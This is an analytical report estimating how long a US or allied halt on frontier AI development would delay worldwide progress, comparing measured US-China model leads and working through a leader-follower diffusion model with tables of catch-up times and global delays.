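# How long a halt by the United States, alone or with allies, would delay AI progress worldwide

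## What a halt would delay, and how the delay is counted

A halt to frontier AI development is a legal ban on making the most capable AI systems more capable. The frontier consists of the best systems at a given date, released or not, and American companies build most of them. If the United States imposed a halt, developers elsewhere, above all in China, could continue. They would reach the capabilities that American companies would have reached without a halt, but later. The length of this delay is disputed and depends on how many countries join the halt.

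In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Their reason was that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

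That last clause contains the standard objection to a national halt, that rivals would overtake a country that stops alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Amodei signed the letter but still holds the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's own, much milder plan. Many campaigners for a pause also accept the point. Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks primarily for an international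 pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

This version of the objection leaves out how long it would take others to catch up. A country that halted would eventually lose its lead whether it was three weeks or three years ahead, but it would gain almost nothing by stopping in the first case and a good deal in the second. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group also argues that a halt would slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

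### What stops and what carries on

Pacing means slowing frontier development by rule without stopping it. The letter left the word undefined, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found it vague enough to cover many policies. IFP's own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. When a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff towards wider use of existing AI or towards safety work. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this version than they do today. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, has in mind something like a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, while they keep selling their existing products.

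*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "halt" only for a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, possibly for decades. The national halt considered here is narrower, since one country can impose it and customers keep the systems they already use.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists its main uses as training advanced systems, deploying them at scale, and running the experiments that lead to better methods. A halt ends training and experiments at the frontier but leaves deployment alone. Under the simplest scheme that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies would have to use all their compute for inference, which is the running of finished models, for outside customers. They would keep their revenue but lose the means to train anything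 stronger.

Some progress would continue despite the halt. Companies could generate training data and store it for use after the halt ends, and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Safety research is harder to classify. It also needs compute, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell it from capability research, because most projects contain some of both. For milder forms of pacing, the group suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company would then have little reason to slip capability research into that work, since it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. In a full halt, the group would still allow safety research if regulators could manage it, but admits that this complicates enforcement.

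The delay depends heavily on how much work stops. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a defence of pauses by single companies, allows for two versions. A company might stop only its frontier training runs, or it might also stop small-scale capability research and move the staff to products and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a company postponing a pretraining run, the first stage of training an AI model, by six weeks while its research continues. The median delay to dangerous capabilities was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A national halt that stopped large training runs but let experiments continue might therefore delay dangerous capabilities by only a small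 fraction of the halt's length.

### Catch-up time and global delay

Any estimate of delay needs an end point, and forecasters use milestones for this. One is the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for AI that fully automates software engineering. AI meets the group's test if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. The group's members have median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for this milestone. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which surpasses the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one illustrative calculation, the group puts TED-AI a year and a half after the Automated Coder if nobody slows down.

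The length of the delay depends on the milestone used to measure it. Lifland modelled a rule that would keep companies from using a new model in AI research for its first 60 to 90 days. He estimated a delay of about two months for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and three and a half to five months for TED-AI.

People often quote catch-up time as though it were global delay, and this second confusion does more damage than the first. Catch-up time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the frontier of a leader that has stopped, so it measures how long the United States could halt before somebody passed it. Global delay is how much later anyone in the world reaches a given milestone because of the halt.

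A hypothetical timeline shows how they differ. Suppose the United States halts in January 2027, when the best Chinese system matches the best American system of July 2026. The raw lead, which is the age of the American capability that China has just attained, is then six months. If American companies had carried on, one of them would have built the Automated Coder in January 2028.

| Event | Without a halt | With a halt from January 2027 |
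|---|---|---|
| China matches the American frontier of January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| The first Automated Coder appears | January 2028, in the United States | July 2029, in China |

In this example, the catch-up time is twelve months, twice the raw lead, because China no longer has newer American models to learn from. The global delay is eighteen months. It depends on the catch-up time and on how long China then takes to get from the old American frontier to the milestone, with nobody ahead to follow. American companies would have made that advance in twelve months, while Chinese companies, with fewer chips, take eighteen. If they took nine, perhaps because American researchers had moved to join them, the Automated Coder would appear in October 2028, and the global delay would be nine months, shorter than the catch-up time.

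The two figures are the same if the United States resumes when China draws level. If it ends the halt then, in January 2028, and its companies resume at their old speed, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029, twelve months late. The AI Futures Project seems to reason this way when it says that slowing down at home can delay progress by at most a year or so, because it expects the United States to speed up again before China takes over. Under Irving's pause for companies, training likewise resumes if nobody else follows. The delay might be shorter, however, if companies progress faster after the halt than they did before it. Chips that pile up unused during a halt can drive a sudden burst of progress afterward, a danger that the AI Futures Project raises mainly for long international agreements.

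So a halt may delay the date at which the world gets the technology by a year or more, even if rivals would catch up with the United States in one year. A critic who cites that one-year catch-up as proof that a halt achieves nothing is considering only national position.

### Who might halt, and what the estimates depend on

The smallest coalition is the United States alone. A larger one adds the United Kingdom and the European Union, which comes close to the second step of Amodei's September plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries. The largest includes every country that supplies advanced chips, adding Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The largest coalition's strength comes from choke points, steps in chip production that only one or a few countries can perform. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make its best chips,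 and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that only ASML in the Netherlands has ever built them. The middle coalition already includes ASML, because the Netherlands is in the European Union, but a law that stops European AI developers does not by itself keep machines or chips from Chinese buyers.

None of the three includes China. The AI Futures Project thinks a deal that included China could delay AI progress by years and potentially decades.

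For all three coalitions the estimates depend on the same inputs:

- The American lead on the day the halt begins.
- Diffusion, the progress a follower gains from the leader's models, publications or secrets. One channel is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- The speed of China's own research once it has no leader to learn from, which depends heavily on its compute. Parrack stresses that the American advantage in compute amounts to years, while the advantage in research amounts to a few months.
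- Relocation, the movement of firms, staff, models or chips out of the countries that have halted.
- Control of the chip supply, and the willingness of the countries that hold it to use it.
- The reaction of the Chinese government, which might race ahead or, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, adopt limits of its own.

### What evidence there is

No country has ever halted frontier development, so the inputs to an estimate of the delay can't come from direct experience. The closest events are small. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, but these affected one company while others kept working. The US government also made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. That suspension took finished models away from users, whereas a halt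 would stop the development of new ones.

Measured gaps between models are the firmest evidence available. One way to measure a gap is to take a Chinese model's score on a common index and find when an American model first beat it. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sums up a model's ability in one number. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, six months earlier. This method compares only released models, although the frontier includes unreleased ones. It also measures the gap while developers in both countries are still advancing, which a halt would change.

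Forecasters try to cover the missing part with scenario models, which simulate progress under different rules. Lifland's figures come from one such model, which the AI Futures Project runs on the median beliefs of its individual forecasters. Lifland warns that the medians it produces come from wide distributions. Such a model can show what follows from a set of beliefs about how research speeds up, but those beliefs are hard to test. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than before, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A six-month lead represents a much larger gap in capability if Anthropic's trend is correct.

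The rest is expert judgement, including the one-year catch-up time. The AI Futures Project gives reasons for that figure in its post, chiefly China's use of American models and algorithms, but no calculation. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed about 400 open research questions, including how international a halt would need to be, and on what time scale. They also asked how long a country would take to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability.

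## How far the best American models are ahead

An estimate of catch-up time starts with the raw lead. Analysts can measure this roughly from published scores by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a common index.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the American lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as of 3 December. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best American models are closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between China and the United States. The top open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 points on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the raw lead was 93 days.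 Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, but a raw lead does not include the leader's gains after it reached the follower's level.

The figure also depends on when the lead is measured. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights on 4 November. Fable 5.1 was 52 days old at the launch, 64 days old when the weights came out and 93 days old when Raschka wrote, though neither model changed in that time. A measured lead grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases something better, and then it drops. The lead therefore looks smallest just after a Chinese launch, when the press is most likely to write about it.

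Few models score exactly the same as an older model, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01 (2026), gives a range for the American lead over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. K3's provisional score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead is 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3-Codex, the older and weaker model, and 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. Raschka's rule picks the first model at or above the score, which gives the lower end of such a range. Drawing a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the gap between the lines gave a lead of 6.1 months.

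### Estimates made in 2026

The US government's figures come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI 2026). CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. It then chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Epoch index is based on the same idea. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a newer Chinese model with American ones of similar ability.

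Epoch AI averaged the lead on its general index over the first months of the year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later reported the result of a cybersecurity-only version of the index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, gave overall judgements after Kimi K3 appeared.

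| Date (2026) | Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Basis | American lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out from the public | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 4 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | American model of similar overall ability | About 6 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 |
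| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July | Lambert | Kimi K3 | Judgement | 3 to 5 |
| July | Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | Judgement | At least 4, best guess 6 |
| September | Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| October | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |
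| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 |

The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months. In May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Several of these observers agree that the lead has shrunk. Lambert says it was usually six to nine months before K3, and AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025.

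### Why the estimates disagree

The largest differences between estimates of the lead come from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb calculated nearly the same gap, 2.2 months, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* CAISI, however, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

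CAISI's scores on individual benchmarks explain the six-month discrepancy. On one mathematics contest, where strong models have almost no room left to improve, V4 Pro got 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. On the combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which a company announcing a product doesn't have to do.

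Kimi K3's results show the same split. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, where only Fable 5 and Sol ranked higher. K3 also came first in a ranking of models by the web pages they build. These results suggest that the American lead had nearly gone, since Sol was then a week old and Fable 5 five weeks old. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older than K3.

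According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, so it is a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability. The Epoch index gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from one another, which is why K3 can be six weeks behind on one index and five months behind on the other. The spread is even wider for K3.1 Pro. On its launch day it was 52 days behind on Raschka's index and, by the commenter's count described earlier, six months behind on Epoch's.

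A company can also tune a model to the tests without training on the actual questions, by concentrating on the kinds of short, checkable problems that benchmarks contain or by letting the model work longer on each one. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran every test of K3 at maximum effort, and he thinks the scores modestly overstate what the model can do in practice. He also suspects that distillation from Claude brought K3 closer to the frontier in later training than in pretraining. He cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who looked mainly at the quality of the pretraining and estimated the gap at about eight months.

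Tuning can't fully explain K3's results, though. Artificial Analysis also has a test of office work whose tasks it keeps entirely private, so Moonshot could not have trained on them. K3 came second on that test with 1543 points, just behind Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of Sol (1501), but it took nearly an hour per task on average.

The gap is larger on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a second test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never took control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. The two institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. AISI had done so for GLM-5.2,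 which got about as far in the simulated attack as a Claude model nearly seven months older. That lag was the top of AISI's range.

Some of the remaining disagreement about cybersecurity comes from measuring the gap at different dates. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Measured in October, that put it six to seven months behind. Measured from 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, the gap was five to six months. This fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, which scores 165 on Epoch's index.

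Trend lines avoid the jumps that come with each release, and they usually give a longer lead than a count made on launch day. For K3, scaling01's trend on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lead of 2.9 months, about twice the launch-day figure. But a trend line can miss a real change of pace. In July scaling01 extended the lines to see when China would match Mythos Preview, whose score on the Epoch index scaling01 estimated at 161. The line for China as a whole reached that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. Moonshot's line reached it on 23 December 2026, with 7 November as the early end of the 90% interval. K3.1 Pro scored 162 on 23 October, six and a half months after the announcement and sooner than either forecast allowed. Mythos Preview's score is an estimate that could be several points off, so one miss doesn't prove that Chinese progress has sped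 up, but it suggests caution about any catch-up time read off a trend line.

In estimating the effect of a halt, the broad indexes and the long tasks deserve more weight than everyday usefulness, because AI research consists of long, difficult work. On 3 December, when Raschka put the lead at three months, the first American model to beat K3.1 Pro on Epoch's index was already more than seven months old. A raw lead of six or seven months between released models is therefore a better starting point than three.

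### Models that companies have not released

All of these counts use release dates, although a company has a model before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected users. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same score on the Epoch index, went on sale on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff first got access to Mythos Preview.

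Counting unreleased models, the actual lead equals the measured lead plus the time American companies hold a model before release, minus the time Chinese companies do. If an American company held its best model for fifteen weeks and a Chinese company held its own for two, a measured lead of three months would mean an actual lead of six.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long Chinese companies hold finished models before releasing them. Mowshowitz recalls that DeepSeek rushed out its R1 model in January 2025 as soon as it was usable, which made the company look less far behind than it was. American companies do more safety testing, and scaling01 thinks this could add a month to the true lead. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models because they were unsure what the government would let them release. So the measured lead is probably shorter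 than the true one, by an amount that may change with every release.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, gives a rough check. K3 was clearly weaker in July, so Mowshowitz calculates that China was then more than three months behind the American frontier. Counting from February, when the staff got access, raises this minimum to more than four and a half months, though scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been identical to the one announced.

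A smaller error in the other direction can make China look further behind than it is. Most of the estimates cover only open-weight Chinese models, but Chinese companies sometimes keep their best models closed. Lambert notes that Alibaba used to offer its largest models only through its own cloud service.

### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

A six-month lead is a wider gap when AI progresses faster. Mowshowitz wrote of K3 that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

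A lead in months can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can handle. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the leader's horizon doubles every D months, a lead of L months means that it can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. Using METR's data, Mozilla found a lead of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can.

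If American progress were twice as fast, so that the horizon doubled every 2.75 months, the same lead of 4.4 months would mean that American models could do tasks three times as long as the follower's. A follower whose own horizon doubles every 5.5 months would need 8.8 months to close that gap, compared with 4.4 months for the first gap.

It is not clear which side is speeding up more. Mozilla's figures show open models improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. In July, scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch index, against about 16 for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, and 14 for Moonshot. Moonshot then gained more than six points in the three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the earlier trend predicted.

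The gap in points has therefore varied. It averaged 8 points in the first months of the year, and Mozilla put it at 5 on 1 September. It was 7 when K3.1 Pro came out and 12 after Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 did not change the raw lead, which was still counted from the April release of the first model to beat K3.1 Pro. A burst of American progress shows up in the raw lead only once Chinese models reach the levels where the burst took place. If American companies automated much of their research and then halted, the published lead in months would at first understate how far ahead they were.

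This affects when to halt. If American progress speeds up and China stays the same number of months behind, a later halt leaves China with more ground to cover, and its catch-up time grows unless its own research has sped up as well. But a later halt also leaves the American frontier closer to the milestone that the halt is supposed to delay. In the earlier example, covering that remaining distance accounted for six of the eighteen months of global delay. A halt just before the Automated Coder would lose those six months, leaving only the catch-up time. Waiting until then would lengthen the delay only if the American lead in capability grew enough to add more than six months to China's catch-up time.

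## How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 estimate of the catch-up time, one year, is longer than its estimate of the raw lead, four to eight months, because part of China's present speed comes from American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this distinction between what Chinese developers get from domestic compute, talent and data and what they get from the United States. A country that did all its own research would close a six-month gap in about six months, but one that mostly copied would take longer because it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy.

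*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts this idea into equations. The paper, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is mainly about how long two rivals could sustain a mutual pause. Its model of a leader and a follower takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, and solves for the amount of diffusion that would make both true. Because the catch-up time is an input, the model can't confirm the one-year estimate. It can show what else must be true if the estimate is right, including how long the global delay would be.

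### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. In the simpler of Gan's two versions, the follower gains a fixed amount a each month from its own research, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. The follower's speed is therefore a + δG. As long as the leader keeps moving, the gap stays open and diffusion continues. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

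dG/dt = −a − δG

If the gap on the day of the halt is G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt. The raw lead depends on the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

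T*/raw lead = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion the ratio is 1, and it rises without limit as u grows.

If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio is 2 and u must be about 3.9, since 4.9 × ln 4.9 / 3.9 ≈ 2. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of China's progress on the day of the halt, and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. China would close 69% of the original gap in the first six months and the other 31% in the next six.

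With the catch-up time fixed at one year, the results vary widely across the AI Futures Project's range for the lead. The last column below shows how long China would need if diffusion stopped completely on the day of the halt, calculated as the raw lead multiplied by 1 + u.

| Raw lead (months) | Catch-up time / raw lead | u | Diffusion's share of China's progress | Months to close the gap by own research alone |
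|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 67 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 30 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 19 |

A four-month US lead is consistent with a one-year catch-up time only if China contributes almost nothing to its own AI progress. An eight-month lead is much easier to reconcile with a one-year catch-up time.

The formula would be more useful if someone could measure diffusion's share directly, because it would then convert a raw lead into a catch-up time. For a six-month lead, the catch-up time would be 8.3 months if the share were one half and 6.9 months if it were one quarter.

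The catch-up time exceeds the raw lead only because diffusion is assumed to fade as the gap closes. If American work kept adding the same amount each month until China drew level, the two would be equal. Fading is plausible for distillation, since a model has less to gain from a stronger one as it approaches the same level. It is less plausible for some of the other American contributions that tilmanr and Schaeffer list, such as smuggled chips and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their work. Existing models would stay on sale during a halt, and smuggled chips would work as well at the end of the catch-up as at the start. In Gan's terms, these contributions belong with China's own research.

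### From catch-up time to global delay

The global delay also depends on how fast China advances once it has caught up. Gan's second version of the model can be used to calculate this, because it tracks capability on an index from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (TED-AI).

In this version, compute doubles every six months in both countries. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity, meaning the speed that the available compute allows at a given level of capability, doubles every twelve months. Better models also speed up research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

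When Gan fits this version to a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of China's initial progress. In the same fit, China's own research moves at 13.1% of the American pace at the same capability and date.

Gan's paper gives no global delay for a permanent American halt, so the delays below are new calculations from its equations. They assume that the United States halts on the day it builds the Automated Coder, the point from which the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good.

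If research capacity is 1 on the day of the halt and doubles every year, it is 2^(t/12) after t months. The amount of research done between two dates is proportional to the increase in capacity between them. The tenfold help from better models cancels out, because both countries get it at the same levels of capability.

1. Without a halt, American capacity rises from 1 to 2^(18/12) = 2.828 by the time TED-AI arrives. Getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI therefore takes a rise of 1.828 at the American pace.
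2. At 0.131 of that pace, China needs a rise of 1.828/0.131, or about 14.
3. China draws level at month 12, when capacity is 2. It reaches TED-AI when capacity is about 16, and 12 × log₂ 16 = 48 months.

TED-AI arrives at month 48 instead of month 18, a global delay of 30 months. China spends twelve months catching up and then 36 months on the stretch that American companies would have covered in 18. The general rule, with κ for the pace of the follower's own research relative to the leader's, is

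2^(t/12) = 2^(T*/12) + 1.828/κ

Gan also considers followers that start six months behind but get less of their progress from the leader through diffusion and more from their own research. The first three columns below come from Gan, and the last two are calculated using the rule above.

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time (months) | TED-AI arrives (month) | Global delay (months) |
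|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 48 | 30 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 37 | 19 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 31 | 13 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 24 | 6 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

When the assumptions change, the global delay changes far more than the catch-up time does. If the catch-up time were nine months instead of twelve, a difference well within the error of a judgement like the AI Futures Project's, the delay would fall by eleven months. The follower in the fourth row learns nothing from the leader and would stay exactly six months behind if the leader kept going. It reaches TED-AI at month 24 with or without a halt, so a halt delays the world only by the six months the leader would have been ahead. A follower with equal compute was already gaining on the leader, so the delay almost disappears.

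If the catch-up time is held at a year, a shorter American lead implies a longer global delay. Refitting the equations to a four-month lead puts China's own research at about 0.04 of the American pace and the global delay at 48 months. With an eight-month lead, the figures are about 0.25 and 21 months. This is because a follower that needs a year to close a smaller gap must depend more on the leader's work, and would therefore be slower on its own. Critics who argue that the American lead is too small for a halt to achieve anything would also have to dispute the one-year catch-up time.

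The time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI matters much less. When Gan refitted the model with that time doubled to 36 months, diffusion's share rose only to 82%. By the same arithmetic, China would then reach TED-AI at about month 70, 34 months late.

### When the halt ends

A government that halted would probably resume eventually. Gan considers a 36-month American pause during which China continues at full speed. China passes the frozen American frontier at month 12, and by month 36 it is about a fifth of the way along the index to TED-AI. The United States then resumes from the Automated Coder and still reaches TED-AI first, at month 39.6.

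American companies start behind but still win because they kept accumulating chips during the halt. With compute doubling every six months, they have 64 times as much at month 36 as on the day of the halt, and eight times the research capacity. Adding the 1.828 required for the remaining progress gives 9.83, and 12 × log₂ 9.83 = 39.6, so they finish at month 39.6, which matches Gan's published figure. They make in 3.6 months the progress that would have taken 18 without the halt. The 36-month halt therefore causes a delay of 39.6 − 18 = 21.6 months.

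The same calculation for other lengths shows how much of a halt the stored-up compute cancels:

| Length of the halt (months) | TED-AI arrives (month) | Global delay (months) | From restart to TED-AI (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| 24 | 30.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 39.6 | 21.6 | 3.6 |
| Permanent | 48 | 30 | (China arrives first) |

In the first row, the United States resumes as China catches up. The AI Futures Project expects such a halt to gain up to a year or so, but on Gan's assumptions it delays TED-AI by only about five months. A halt could last almost 46 months before China reached TED-AI first, but each extra month shortens the time between the end of the halt and TED-AI. If the halt is meant to give people more time with systems just below that level, this is a serious drawback.

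It is doubtful that American compute would keep growing like this. Companies barred from training new models might order fewer chips, since only demand for existing systems would pay for them. Gan acknowledges that pacing can change the incentive to invest, but the model leaves this out. If American research compute stopped growing during the halt and then resumed its growth, each month of halt would delay the United States by a full month. Under that assumption, a 36-month pause would put American TED-AI at month 54, six months after China's, and the longest halt that kept the United States first would be 30 months.

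Another omission works in the other direction. The model allows diffusion only from the leader to the follower, so when the United States resumes, it learns nothing from the Chinese systems that have passed it. In practice, American companies could study those systems, especially if China published the weights.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Suppose it advances at a steady speed ν, and the follower's own research speed is a. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG each month and drifts toward (ν − a)/δ, where it stops changing. If ν is at least as large as a, that level is zero or higher, so the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the final milestone first. Any speed below a + δG₀ still narrows the gap, so a leader can stay ahead while its catch-up time shrinks.

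In the accelerating version, the threshold becomes a share of the leader's compute. Gan assumes that a company at full speed puts half its compute into capability research. Since speed varies with the square root of compute, matching a follower that moves at 0.131 of the full pace takes 0.5 × 0.131², or about 0.86%, of the leader's compute. If the leader uses only 0.5%, China overtakes it after about 20 months.

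For several research shares, Gan reports the shortest catch-up time the leader would face at any point. These delays also follow from the equations.

| Share of American compute in capability research | TED-AI arrives (month) | Global delay (months) | Shortest catch-up time on the way (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 18 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 33 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 2.5% | 38 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 0.85% | 47 | 29 | About 0 |

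At a 0.85% share, the world reaches TED-AI only a month earlier than under a permanent American halt, and the United States gets there just as China catches up. This leaves no margin for error, because China would get there first if it were even slightly faster than estimated. A 5% share gives half the delay of a permanent halt but leaves the United States several months to react.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder limit that would cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress expected once AI improves itself. In Gan's equations, a 15% share that begins at the Automated Coder delays TED-AI by seven months. The two figures are compatible because a cap that starts before the Automated Coder also slows the approach to it. Larsen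 and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

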